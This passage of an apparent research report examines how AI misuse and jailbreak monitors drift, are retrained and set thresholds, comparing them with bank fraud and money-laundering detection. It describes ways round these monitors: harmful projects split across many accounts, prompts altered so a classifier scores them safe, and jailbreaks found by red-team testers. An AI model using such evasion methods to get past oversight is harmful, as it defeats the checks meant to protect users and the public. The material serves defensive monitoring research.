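| Retrained weekly on true labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Retrained weekly on its own labels | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Surprisingly, a detector can keep itself up to date without new information from people. Piet and colleagues attribute this to how slowly jailbreaks changed. After one week the detector was slightly less confident about the newest jailbreaks but still labelled nearly all of them correctly, and training on them restored its confidence before the next small change.

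Retraining a detector on its own labels only works if the detector starts out good enough. When the researchers gave it one week of labelled data at the start instead of a month, it could no longer reach a false positive rate of 0.1% this way. At 0.3%, it caught 97.3% of jailbreaks with weekly retraining, 95.6% with monthly retraining, and 95.5% with retraining every two months, the same as with no retraining. At 1%, retraining on its own labels was worse than not retraining, catching at best 97.5% of jailbreaks compared with 98.0%. With true labels, the detector caught at least 99.6% in all these tests.

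Saving money on retraining caused similar problems. When the researchers used only the half of the data that the detector was least sure about, where the new jailbreaks should be, recall at 1% false positives fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. A cheaper version of the detector, in which they retrained only the last step, fell from 96.4% to 95.6% when it learned from its own labels. They ran most of these experiments only once, so differences of a point or less may be noise, but the pattern is what one would expect, because a detector trained on its own labels also learns from the wrong ones.

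Slow change is the crucial condition, and Piet and colleagues built a second detector for cases where it fails. They call the method active monitoring. It ignores what a prompt looks like and tests what it does:

1. If the model's answer to a prompt was harmful, the system takes a closer look at the prompt.
2. Another language model separates the reusable part of the prompt from the particular request.
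3. The system combines the reusable part with ten other requests, each for a different type of harm, and gives them to a small test model.
4. If the answers contain at least five types of harm, the system classifies the prompt as a jailbreak.

At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that had produced a harmful answer, and 81.5% of all attempts. On these familiar jailbreaks it was clearly worse than the retrained detector, which had near-perfect scores when jailbreaks changed gradually. But active monitoring did better on two families of machine-generated attacks that appeared nowhere in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 51% of one family and 79% of the other, while the retrained detector caught 10% and 14%.

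The behaviour-based method has this advantage because a jailbreak's purpose stays the same when its wording changes. But the method is expensive and works only for harms that a test can reproduce. A company can test whether a prompt makes a model misbehave, but it can't run a similar test to find out whether someone asking about a network is its administrator or an intruder.

The rise in misses from 0.2% to 5.5% is probably closer to the minimum for a neglected detector in real use than to a typical figure. The researchers assumed that attackers either don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. They also assumed that P(*y*|*x*) stays fixed, so that a prompt that counts as a jailbreak in February still counts as one in December. Their experiment therefore measures the effect of new wording, but not of attackers who react or policies that change. The jailbreaks were also of a kind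 that people copied from public websites in 2023, and their popularity rose and fell over weeks. An attacker who automated the search for new methods would change them much faster.

### Noticing a change without knowing the answers

Piet and colleagues could calculate a miss rate because they knew which prompts were jailbreaks. A company monitoring live traffic doesn't know this, but it can check whether the monitor's scores are still distributed as they were when the monitor was new.

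Banks have a standard tool for this, the population stability index. They use it mostly in credit scoring, to check whether today's applicants still resemble the people on whose records the bank built its model. The bank divides the scores into bands, notes what share of cases it expects in each band and what share it actually gets, and adds up one term per band:

PSI = Σ (actual − expected) × ln(actual / expected)

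The index is zero if nothing has changed and grows as the two distributions move apart. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the usual rule of thumb to a 1994 text by Lewis. Under this rule, an index below 0.10 means the population is stable and the bank need do nothing. Between 0.10 and 0.25, the bank should investigate, and above 0.25 it may have to rebuild the model.

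Suppose a misuse monitor normally puts 80% of conversations in its low band, 15% in the middle and 5% in the high band, and the shares then move to 70%, 20% and 10%.

| Score band | Expected | Actual | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 70% | 0.013 |
| Middle | 15% | 20% | 0.014 |
| High | 5% | 10% | 0.035 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.062 |

By the rule of thumb this population is stable, although the number of high-scoring conversations has doubled.

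The thresholds fail because they stay the same regardless of the number of cases. Potgieter and colleagues simulated portfolios of borrowers divided into ten bands. With only 50 borrowers, the index reached 0.25 in 24% of trials in which nothing had changed. With 500 borrowers and a moderate real change, it reached 0.25 in only 0.03% of trials. A small bank may therefore rebuild a good model because of random variation, and a large bank may keep a model that no longer fits.

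AI companies have large samples. When nothing has changed, the index multiplied by the number of cases follows a known distribution (chi-square, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bands). With three bands, the product exceeds 6 by chance only about one time in twenty. In the example above, 1,000 conversations give a product of 62. An index of 0.06 across millions of conversations is therefore certain to reflect a real change, regardless of the rule of thumb.

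The index would work even less well for real misuse monitors, because their top band is much smaller than 5%. If the flagged share of traffic rises from 0.1% to 0.2%, the index is about 0.0007, less than a hundredth of the level at which a bank would start to investigate, even though reviewers have twice as many alerts. Potgieter and colleagues propose that banks first decide how many percentage points any band may move, then test whether the real change exceeds that limit, taking sample size into account. This is a clear improvement, because someone has to decide how much change is acceptable. Their method also requires the limit to be no larger than the smallest band's expected share, so a company with a tiny top band has to choose a tight limit.

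Leong tested a method that compares the most recent 100 or 200 scores in a continuous stream with a fixed set from earlier, harmless traffic. For every possible score, it calculates the share of each set at or below that score. The largest gap between the two shares is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. The system raises an alarm if this gap is bigger than it usually gets on unchanged traffic.

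Leong ran this 800 times, with four safety classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased requests, mixed languages and jailbreaks from public collections. Each run had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 changed ones. The alarm went off at some point in every run, but Leong counted only 86.8% of the runs as valid detections. In the others, the alarm went off too early or also went off on a comparison stream without any change. When the alarm used the last 100 scores, valid detections took about 40 prompts on average. The delay depended on the combination of classifier and change. Detecting paraphrases took an average of 28 prompts with one classifier and 86 with another, so a company can't test this kind of alarm on one classifier and assume it will work equally well on another.

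The conditions were very favourable, though. Most of the changed prompts were harmful, so the stream went from no misuse to almost all misuse, which no company will experience. In simulations where only part of the traffic was harmful, harmful prompts had to reach 20% of it before the method caught the change at least 80% of the time. Another method, which adds up small deviations over a long period, reached that detection rate at 4%, after about 930 prompts. In the earlier example, misuse was 1 conversation in 100,000, so even 4% would be a 4,000-fold increase.

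An alarm based on all of a company's scores will therefore react to ordinary users much sooner than to attackers. Leong's results on harmless traffic are consistent with this. When the harmless prompts came from five sources instead of one, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. It fell to 2.6% after Leong reset the threshold using a sample of the mixed traffic, but a company would have to repeat this whenever its mix of users changes.

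A successful attack on the classifier is even harder to notice in this way. Leong tested an alarm that monitored one classifier's scores, using 22 harmful prompts that someone had altered so that this classifier scored them as safe. The alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs. This is expected, because an attacker who gets harmful prompts scored like everyone else's leaves no change in the scores to detect. A different classifier, which the alterations had not targeted, gave many of the same prompts high scores, and the alarm monitoring it went off in 14 of 40 runs. These results are a reason to monitor more than one classifier, but with only 22 prompts, reused in every run, they are a demonstration rather than a measured detection rate.

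Leong also compared the classifiers' internal representations of the prompts, which can change even when the scores do not. This comparison detected all 120 changed streams in a smaller test, with false alarm rates between 0% and 10% depending on the classifier. But it shows only that the prompts have changed, not whether the classifier now makes more mistakes.

Leong then tested whether the system could adjust itself to the change. The method gives more weight to the old labelled examples that most resemble the new traffic, and uses them to decide when the classifier should flag its answer as uncertain. It made almost no difference for three of the four classifiers, because the software could distinguish old from new traffic so easily that it gave every old example the same minimum weight. Simplifying the representations helped two classifiers on one kind of change. For one of them, the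 share of new prompts whose correct label was among those the system listed as possible rose from 55.5% to 88.5%. Still, old labels can help only to the extent that the old traffic resembles the new.

### Labels that come late, or only for some cases

Someone eventually has to find out which of the new cases were really misuse. Card fraud offers the best evidence on how this goes wrong, because Dal Pozzolo and colleagues worked with a payment company and studied more than 75 million transactions. About 0.2% were fraudulent.

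In such a system the labels come from two sources. Investigators phone the holders of the most suspicious cards and learn within a day or so whether the payments were genuine. For all other payments, the company waits to see whether customers notice a fraud on their statement and report it. If nobody complains within a set time, such as a month, the company assumes the payment was genuine and labels it that way for training.

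Fraud keeps changing, so a classifier trained on older payments works less well. To measure this effect, the researchers compared a classifier trained on the latest payments, all correctly labeled, with one trained on payments at least a week old. The first could not exist in practice, because nobody can check every payment on the day it happens. It did better on every measure, which shows that labels become less useful after even one week.

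The investigators' labels are fresh, but they cover only payments that the classifier has already flagged. Statisticians call this sample selection bias, and such labels are often called selective labels. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) explains that a classifier trained on them learns to tell frauds from false alarms among risky payments, and may do badly on the ordinary payments that make up nearly all the traffic.

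Their later experiments confirmed this. A classifier trained only on investigators' labels was better than one trained on the delayed labels at picking the 100 cards that investigators should check each day, even though it was by far the worst at ranking all payments by risk. The best way to pick cards was to train the two classifiers separately and average their scores. When the researchers created a sudden change by joining payments from two different months, the combined system lost 7.7% of its precision, while the classifier trained on delayed labels alone lost 12.5%.

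A standard statistical correction for biased samples gives more weight to cases that were unlikely to be included. Here it made the results worse. The payments most likely to be fraud are also the most likely to reach an investigator, so the correction gives the least weight to the cases that matter most. The same correction worked when the researchers created a bias unrelated to fraud by sampling only payments above €500.

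Checking some payments at random would be a more direct remedy. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues doubt that investigators would agree to it, because every random check takes time they could spend on a suspicious card. This reluctance is understandable in card fraud, where the company eventually hears about many of the frauds it missed.

Banks looking for money laundering and AI companies looking for misuse rarely find out which cases they missed, so most of the delayed labels never arrive. If they copied the card companies and treated every case without a complaint as harmless, they would label nearly every case they had missed as harmless and then train the next monitor on those wrong labels.

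A made-up example shows how misleading the remaining labels can be. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of misuse by a familiar method and 10% of misuse by a new one. At first, all 100 daily cases use the familiar method, and the monitor catches 90. A year later, half of them use the new method, and the monitor catches 45 of the old kind and 5 of the new. Its recall has fallen from 90% to 50%, and the new method accounts for 90% of the cases it misses. But the reviewers see only the 50 cases it caught. They find the new method in one confirmed case out of ten, so they may reasonably consider it a minor problem.

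## What if misuse is spread across many transactions or accounts?

Monitors miss some misuse because it is spread across many cases, none of which contains enough to raise suspicion. Banks call this structuring. American banks must report cash deposits above $10,000, so someone with $50,000 in drug money may split it into smaller deposits, each of which could be the takings of a small shop.

US law makes structuring a crime in itself. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for American bank examiners, defines structuring as conducting transactions in order to avoid the report, whatever the amounts and however many days, people or banks are involved. Structuring is still among the suspected crimes that banks report most often.

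A bank can't tell a customer's purpose from the deposits alone. FFIEC gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and another $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should not assume this is structuring, and may have to review the account's history and what it knows about the customer. FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) confirms that deposits near the reporting threshold don't oblige a bank to file a suspicious activity report unless it has reason to suspect evasion.

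### From the payment to the network

Banks have responded by judging payments together rather than one at a time. The smallest such group is one customer's transactions in a day. According to FFIEC's *Currency Transaction Reporting*, the daily total for a cash report must include all the cash that the bank knows a person has paid in at any of its domestic branches. The bank totals withdrawals in the same way. This only works if the bank knows who is making each transaction, so it checks identity documents and records names, addresses and tax numbers.

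Daily totals miss deposits made on different days. FinCEN notes that banks needn't add these deposits together for the cash report, although such deposits can still be structuring. To find them, a bank has to watch the account for weeks. A longer window reveals slower schemes, but the bank has to store more of every customer's history, and much of the money may be gone by the time the bank sees the pattern.

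Launderers can also use other people's accounts, so banks look for customers who act together. Under the American rules on cash reports, if one person owns several companies, the bank should presume that the companies are independent and count their cash separately. It may combine their cash if it finds evidence that they aren't independent, for example that they share staff and an address, or that one company keeps paying another's bills. Linking customers takes more data about each of them, and a wrong link makes one customer look suspicious because of what another did.

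When a scheme moves money through several banks, each bank sees only some of the payments. Network analysis maps accounts as points and payments as lines between them to find suspicious patterns, such as money that spreads from one account through many others and then comes together again. It is most useful with data from many banks, which makes it the most intrusive step and the hardest to arrange legally.

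### Project Aurora

The Innovation Hub of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, tested how much the wider view helps. For its *Project Aurora* (2023), researchers generated two months of artificial payments among 155,250 people and businesses using 29 financial institutions in six countries. They then added two types of laundering: chains of accounts that split money up and recombine it, and groups of deposits below the reporting threshold.

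The researchers ran a set of rules and four machine learning models on this data, first using only what a single institution could see, then what a country could see, then the data from all six countries. They also tested ways to protect the data, such as encrypting account details and adding random noise to payments before pooling them. The table compares the results with those from using rules in a single bank.

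| What the monitor used | Launderers found | Reduction in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| One bank's data, rules | up to 25% | (baseline) |
| One bank's data, machine learning | more than twice as many | about 40% |
| One country's pooled data, protected | about 60% | close to 80% |
| Six countries' pooled data, protected | about 75% | about 80% |
| Six countries' pooled data, unprotected | about 80% | over 75% |

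The project's headline result is that machine learning on pooled data can find 75% of launderers, compared with 25% for rules in one bank. A bank could get roughly half of this improvement by replacing its rules with machine learning, without sharing any data, and pooling accounts for the rest. The best model on pooled data was a graph neural network, which learns from an account's connections as well as from its own payments.

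The researchers also tried federated learning, in which banks train a model together without sharing their data. The model found slightly under 70% of launderers. False positives fell by only 40%, no more than one bank could achieve alone, and the banks could not follow a scheme from one institution to the next.

All of these numbers depend on artificial data. The researchers built the laundering schemes as networks, so one would expect a method that looks for networks to find them. Every scheme finished within 14 days, and the patterns stayed the same over time. All institutions recorded the same fields with nothing missing, and the models learned from perfectly labelled examples. Real banks have incomplete records and few confirmed cases, and real launderers would change their methods once they knew about the pool. Aurora is good evidence that pooled payments contain information that no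 single bank has, but it doesn't show what share of real launderers a pool would catch. The researchers called for real-world pilots, which the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Aurora* web page still listed as an aim in July 2025.

A later simulation, *Project Hertha* by the BIS Innovation Hub and the Bank of England, found a much smaller benefit. It modelled 1.8 million accounts and 308 million payments in one country over a year. Banks working alone found 44% of the illicit accounts. The payment system, which has data on transfers between all the banks but little on their customers, found 39% with an equivalent model. When the banks added the payment system's risk scores to their own models, they found 49%. For types of scheme missing from the training data, the share rose from 33% to 41%. The payment system's data helped most with schemes that ran through many accounts at several banks.

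Hertha is probably the better guide to what the wider view adds, because only the data changed and the models stayed the same. It may understate the benefit for international schemes, since it left out business accounts and had no cross-border data. Even with a network view, the payment system's model needed labelled examples from past cases. Without them, it could only look for anomalies and found 6% of illicit accounts, compared with 39% when it had them.

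### Harm divided among AI conversations

An AI company has the same problem when someone divides a harmful project among several conversations or accounts, because a monitor that checks each one separately misses the project as a whole. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how three Chinese AI companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude as training material for their own models, an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. According to The Hacker News (2026), one network ran over 20,000 accounts at once, mixed this traffic with requests from unrelated customers, and replaced accounts as Anthropic banned them.

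The simplest extension is to track misuse across all of a user's conversations. *Magnet* (Isak and Dressman, 2026) describes a monitor that keeps a running list, for each user, of the attack components the AI has supplied. Experts first write down the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model identifies any that the AI supplied, and the monitor adds them to the user's list. It flags the user once the list covers a set share of the components for any one kind of attack.

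On 336 test scenarios, a detector that judged each session separately caught 44.6% of attacks, with a precision of 96.2%. The running list caught 75.0%, with a precision of about 95%. Both precision figures would be much lower in real traffic, because attacks were far more common in the test. If half of the scenarios were attacks, the running list's false positive rate was about 3.6%. With one attacker per 1,000 users, its precision would be only 2%.

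The test covered only two kinds of harm, and the method can't detect an attack that no expert has broken down in advance. It also assumes that each attacker stays on one account. Isak and Dressman suggest that the next step is to link accounts through payment details, devices or internet addresses.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, link accounts by the content of the requests instead. "Stateful" means that the monitor remembers earlier requests, including those from other users. It works on live traffic as follows:

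1. A standard monitor reads the new request and the conversation so far, and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Software converts the text into a list of numbers, chosen so that similar texts get similar numbers.
3. The monitor compares these numbers with the centres of existing clusters of related requests. It adds the request to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough. Comparing it with every earlier conversation would take too long.
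4. If the cluster has gathered enough suspicion, another language model reads the new request together with the most suspicious earlier ones, and decides whether to allow it.

To decide whether a cluster needs this closer reading, the monitor takes its *k* highest suspicion scores and checks whether

*s*₁ + *s*₂ + … + *s*ₖ > *T*

where *T* is a threshold that the researchers set using separate data. Each of several earlier requests must also be fairly suspicious in its own right, so a large pile of harmless ones isn't enough. A single request can trigger the closer reading too, if its own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal.

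Suppose *k* is 5, *T* is 2.5, and only requests scoring at least 0.8 are reviewed individually. Five related requests from five accounts, each scoring 0.6, would all pass a standard monitor. But their scores add up to 3, which is above *T*, so the second model reads them. A bank similarly adds up a customer's cash deposits for the day, except that the bank knows the deposits come from one person.

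For the test, the researchers built an AI system that spread practice hacking tasks across separate agents. They hid its conversations among records of ordinary coding and web tasks, with either 10 or 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused any of its harmful requests.

| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Campaigns caught | Harmless conversations refused |
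|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |

Memory helps by between 6 and 12 percentage points. It can also reduce how often honest users are refused. In the larger stream, the stateful monitor could catch 85.0% of campaigns while refusing 4.30% of harmless conversations, whereas the standard monitor refused 9.01% to catch as many. The stateful monitor also caught attacks about 30% earlier and added negligible delay to roughly 99% of requests.

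Brown and colleagues overstate the problem when they call standard monitors "structurally blind" to divided attacks. The standard monitor caught more than half of the campaigns, presumably because some pieces looked suspicious on their own. But refusing one request doesn't necessarily end a campaign, since the attacker may carry on from other accounts.

The larger difficulty is the base rate. Even with 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, misuse was about 1,000 times as common as at the AI company in the earlier example. At a false positive rate of 1.47%, that company would wrongly refuse about 147,000 conversations a day. Brown and colleagues report that the advantage of memory shrinks as harmless traffic grows. A real company also serves many security professionals, whose legitimate work looks more like an attack than ordinary coding does.

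Six testers with full access to the monitor's workings then spent two months attacking it. They showed that a determined attacker can still complete part of a task unnoticed, but also that the monitor catches some ordinary jailbreaks it was not designed for. Attackers tend to try variants of the same jailbreak from several accounts, and these variants end up near one another in the clusters.

### Is linking users surveillance?

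To find a few coordinated attackers, a company has to compare everyone else's conversations too. Network analysis in banking follows money that moved between accounts, but the stateful monitor links people who may never have had any contact, so it might refuse someone's request partly because of what strangers asked. Other methods reveal more about identity. Anthropic traced the distillation campaigns partly through internet addresses and technical data about requests, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Firms Hit Claude with Distillation Attacks, Anthropic Warns*. Used more widely, such methods could connect a person's work account with a private one they had reasons to keep separate. The linked data is also worth stealing, and the Aurora researchers call it a potential "honeypot".

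A company can reduce the intrusion by deleting the links quickly, but it will then miss any scheme that takes longer than the retention period. Keeping everything can also make detection worse. Brown and colleagues found that ambiguous requests caused many false positives when they stayed in a cluster's memory for too long. One compromise is to delete the conversations early and keep only the ticks on the running list that Isak and Dressman propose. Even so, a record that someone has collected most of the components of a weapon is very sensitive, especially if it's wrong. Because Isak and Dressman's method never removes a tick, a curious but harmless user could also fill a list over several years.

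Pseudonyms are another safeguard. The system that links accounts receives codes instead of names, and only an authorised person can look up who is behind a code. The evidence from banking is encouraging. The payment system in Hertha had only the time, amount and purpose of each payment and codes for the two parties, yet it found nearly as many illicit accounts as the banks did. In Aurora, protecting the pooled data lowered recall by about five percentage points. However, the BIS Innovation Hub warns that someone with the decryption key or enough outside information may still be able to identify people. Its researchers tried the safer option of keeping all the data encrypted during analysis, but the encrypted files were too large. Conversations are also harder to disguise than payments, because people mention their names, employers and illnesses.

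The company can also closely read only the cases that score above a threshold. When the payment system in Hertha flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 95% of them were illicit, although it missed most of the other illicit accounts. A high threshold protects innocent people from investigation, but the company still collects their data, because the monitor has to score and compare every request before it can escalate any.

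Looking at all of one account's conversations together is fairly easy to defend, since the company already has them and the user knows it, but comparing different users' conversations is harder to justify. A gain of about ten percentage points may be enough reason to do it for biological weapons or serious cyberattacks, but probably not for spam. The American rule for companies with a common owner treats them as separate until there is specific evidence that they act together, which is a sensible default for AI users too. By that standard, a similarity between two users' requests could justify a closer look, but not a ban.

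## How should a monitor be updated, and how fast?

The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes three kinds of update. In a refresh, a bank trains its model again on recent data on a fixed schedule, such as once a year. In retraining, the bank does the same work because something has gone wrong, such as a fall in precision. In redevelopment, the bank changes the model's design, because new data no longer fixes the problem or because criminals now do something the model cannot detect. TD Bank, by contrast, left its monitoring system essentially unchanged for years.

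### One update, step by step

Suppose a financial intelligence unit warns banks that launderers are paying students to receive money and pass it on. A bank first works out how exposed it is. It may have few student customers, or an existing rule may already catch most of these cases. If the remaining risk is more than the bank will accept, it has to add another control.

Next, someone writes down how the crime would show up in the bank's data. For example, a student's account might receive money from several people who have never paid into it before, and most of the money might leave within a day. Some crimes have only a few such signs, but others have many. One of these is VAT carousel fraud, in which companies trade goods across borders in a circle and claim back tax that one of them never paid. For crimes with many signs, the Association wants the list to be complete and to include only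 signs that occur in practice.

The bank then needs examples, but it has hardly any for a new crime. It can start with a targeted rule, a simple points score or a model that flags unusual behaviour. A rule might raise an alert when a student receives money from five new senders in a week and passes on 80% of it within a day. This would also flag a student who collects rent from five new flatmates and pays the landlord. Once analysts have confirmed enough real cases, the bank can train a model to distinguish the crime from innocent transfers like these. If the bank has a separate small model for each kind of crime, it can add or rebuild one without changing the others. A single general model is better at detecting combinations of signs, but the bank will find it harder to tell how well that model covers any particular crime.

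Before release, the bank tests the new version on the new crime and on the crimes the old version already caught. The new crime has no reliable labels, so analysts review a sample of the alerts and some cases that scored just under the threshold. For the old crimes, the bank can check how many past SARs the new version would have produced. The Association calls a standard of "no SAR left behind" unrealistic and asks for a net improvement instead. That is sensible as long as the bank also compares results for each kind of crime, which the Association recommends too. Otherwise, the bank could approve a version that produces 10% more SARs in total but misses nearly all the terrorist financing cases the old one caught.

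Software companies have more to teach than banks about releasing an update. *Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (Swanda, Chang et al., 2025) describes the practice at Cisco, which sells monitors to businesses that use language models. Cisco never alters a version that customers are using. It installs the new version beside the old one and runs it on stored prompts, then on live traffic in "shadow mode", where the new version scores every request but blocks none. The team compares the two versions' recall, false positive rate and share of traffic flagged. If the differences look acceptable, Cisco moves customers over gradually, and it can move them back at once because the old version is still running.

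The Dutch Banking Association doesn't require such a parallel run by default. This is understandable, since a bank's analysts may have to review two sets of alerts. An AI company has less reason to skip one, because running a second classifier in the background mostly takes computation. Anthropic ran the system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) in the background throughout December 2025.

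AI companies can also find new misuse in a way that banks can't, by prompting the model to assess its own conversations. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic adds a short instruction to do this after each of Claude's responses. Claude then labels whether the request may be harmful, the kind of harm involved and how urgently a human should review it. This takes little extra compute because the model has already processed the conversation. At a false positive rate of 1%, Claude Fable 5 flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier flagged, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

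These percentages measure agreement with another classifier, not recall. More important for updating, the method has since June 2026 uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, and the company has used the method to improve its other classifiers. One weakness is that the model judges its own conversations, so whatever misled it when answering may mislead it again when judging.

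### Where should the threshold be?

Every new version needs a threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case. In principle, the company should lower the threshold as long as the harm this prevents is worth more than the extra reviews and the wrongly blocked users. Let *p* be the chance that a conversation with a given score is misuse, *H* the expected harm that flagging it prevents if it is, *R* the cost of a review and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless user. The company should flag the conversation when

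*pH* > *R* + (1 − *p*)*B*

which is the same as

*p* > (*R* + *B*) / (*H* + *B*)

The AI company from the earlier example has 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are misuse. Suppose a review costs $10, a wrongful block costs $5 in lost business and goodwill, and catching a case of misuse prevents $20,000 of harm on average. The break-even chance is then 15 / 20,005, or about 1 in 1,300. The table shows made-up results for three bands of scores.

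| Score | Conversations a day | Misuse among them | Harm prevented | Cost of reviews and wrongful blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.9 | 2,090 | 70 | $1,400,000 | $31,000 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 8,000 | 20 | $400,000 | about $120,000 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 40,000 | 5 | $100,000 | about $600,000 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 is clearly worth it, although only 1 in 400 of the extra alerts is real. Lowering it again to 0.7 loses half a million dollars a day. But at 0.7 the monitor still prevents $1.9 million of harm in total for about $750,000, so anyone who looked only at the totals would think the lower threshold was fine.

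The right threshold depends heavily on *H*. If each case of misuse did $200,000 of harm, flagging the third band would prevent $1 million of harm and be worth its cost. A company should therefore set a lower threshold for biological weapons than for spam, and it may have to lower its thresholds when it releases a more capable model, even if the classifier works as well as before. *B* also varies by user. Anthropic wants security professionals to be able to scan their own code with its models, and a wrongful block costs them more than someone who is just curious.

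For the worst harms, nobody knows *H* to within a factor of a hundred. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) therefore set limits on false positives first, then chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks within those limits. On a set of ordinary multi-turn conversations, their system could wrongly refuse at most 0.5 percentage points more than the model did without it. On two sets of single questions, they allowed about 5%. This approach is practical, but choosing a limit still implicitly sets a value on harm, even though nobody has to state it.

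Banks also consider how many alerts their investigators can handle, and the Dutch Banking Association suggests that thresholds could sometimes be adjusted to the number of staff available. A bank short of investigators could then let more crime through without anyone having decided that this is acceptable.

### Starting from a written rulebook

A new kind of misuse leaves an AI company with the same shortage of examples that the bank had with its students. Constitutional Classifiers get around it by generating the examples. Sharma and colleagues proceed as follows:

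1. People write a "constitution", a list of the kinds of content that the classifier should block and the kinds it should allow. For chemical weapons, purifying restricted chemicals is on the first list and explaining high-school chemistry is on the second.
2. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every category.
3. Software varies these examples by translating them, rephrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques. Another model invents new attacks.
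4. The researchers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers, adding ordinary harmless text to both.

The list of permitted content is as important as the list of banned content. Without it, a classifier trained on thousands of examples about dangerous chemicals may learn to block chemistry in general.

The first version showed that refusing more requests is an easy way to make a system more secure. About 183 active testers, offered rewards of up to $15,000, spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more looking for a single method that would get detailed answers to ten dangerous questions, and none found one. But the system refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, which made it impractical to release.

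The researchers then wrote a new constitution for chemical weapons alone, with a longer list of permitted content, and improved the training. The model with classifiers blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts that used techniques absent from the training, compared with 14% for the same model without them. Refusals of real traffic rose by only 0.38 percentage points, and the computation needed to run the model rose by 23.7%. The narrower subject probably explains part of why refusals rose so little. When the researchers applied the improved method to the original constitution, which also covers biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the false positive rate was about 1.74%. A company therefore can't assume that adding a new category will cause as few wrongful refusals as the last one did.

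Further testing found weaknesses in the design, which judged requests and answers separately. Cunningham and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request. This took more compute, so they added a lighter first stage, which is a probe in the final version. The probe checks all traffic and passes about 5.5% of it to a larger classifier, and the system then combines both scores. In the table, a serious weakness is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

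| Design | Extra computation (old design = 100%) | Serious weaknesses found | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and answers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, then a larger one | 28% | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Probe first, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

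The saving in computation is the most impressive result. Cunningham and colleagues also compare the 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from the 2025 paper, but their own version of the old design refused only 0.073%, so the redesign accounts for little of that fall. The security figures are based on so few events that testers would have found at most one weakness about half the time even if the final design were no better than the one before it. The three newer designs together provide stronger evidence, with 8 weaknesses in 993,000 attempts, less than half the old design's rate. However, experts outside the reward programme who worked hard and used automated tools found general jailbreaks for the third design in the table.

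Writing new text is a fast way to start covering a new category, and anyone can read the text to see what the classifier is supposed to do. But this works only for harms that someone has thought of and that show up in a single conversation, so it can't cover distillation.

### Learning from a few new cases

Jailbreaks are a slightly different problem, because the category of misuse stays the same while users find new ways to disguise their requests. In 2025 Anthropic described its plan for repairing its classifiers after someone finds a new jailbreak. The company would generate many artificial jailbreaks that resemble the new one and train a new classifier on them, so a single example can be enough to build a training set.

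Cisco responds even faster by first releasing signatures, which are patterns that its software looks for in text. Every night, the software collects new research papers and security reports, and scores each threat by how much the technique matters, how credible the source is, how attractive the targeted model is and how easily someone could carry out the attack. Analysts review the highest-scoring threats and write a signature if an attack uses recognisable wording. Cisco tests the signature against all its stored prompts to see what else it would block, then releases it to customers in stages. Retrained models follow after several days to weeks of checks.

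A signature is like the bank's first rule about students. It catches the known version of an attack and little else, but its effects are easy to predict, and the company can withdraw it without affecting anything else. Swanda and colleagues give no figures for how fast the signatures go out or how many attacks they stop, so their paper is better evidence for the design than for how well it works.

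Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, try to remove the people from this process. Their detector is a small language model with 137 million parameters. When a prompt arrives, the detector turns it into a list of numbers, *f*, and measures how far these are from the average for its safe and unsafe training examples:

*d* = √((*f* − *μ*)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the average, and Σ describes how the numbers normally vary, so a gap counts for more in a direction where ordinary prompts vary little. If the prompt is further from both averages than 99% of the training examples, the system treats it as a new kind of attack and trains on it immediately.

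The researchers tested this on ten known types of jailbreak, feeding in one prompt at a time. The detector typically reached its best performance on a new type after two prompts, while Llama Guard, a widely used open detector, needed four. The hardest type took 38 prompts. Each update took 0.6 seconds.

This is fast, but Yang and colleagues updated the detector only with prompts they already knew to be attacks, which left out the hardest part, telling which prompts are attacks. In their test of the distance measure, about 33 of 954 familiar prompts (3.5%) also counted as unfamiliar. At the AI company in the example, that would be about 350,000 harmless conversations a day. If the system learned to block all of these, it would be training on 350,000 wrong labels and fewer than 100 right ones. Real users also write in ways that no training set includes, so the true figure could well be higher.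 It therefore makes sense to have someone review an unfamiliar prompt before labeling it an attack.

### What a fast update can break

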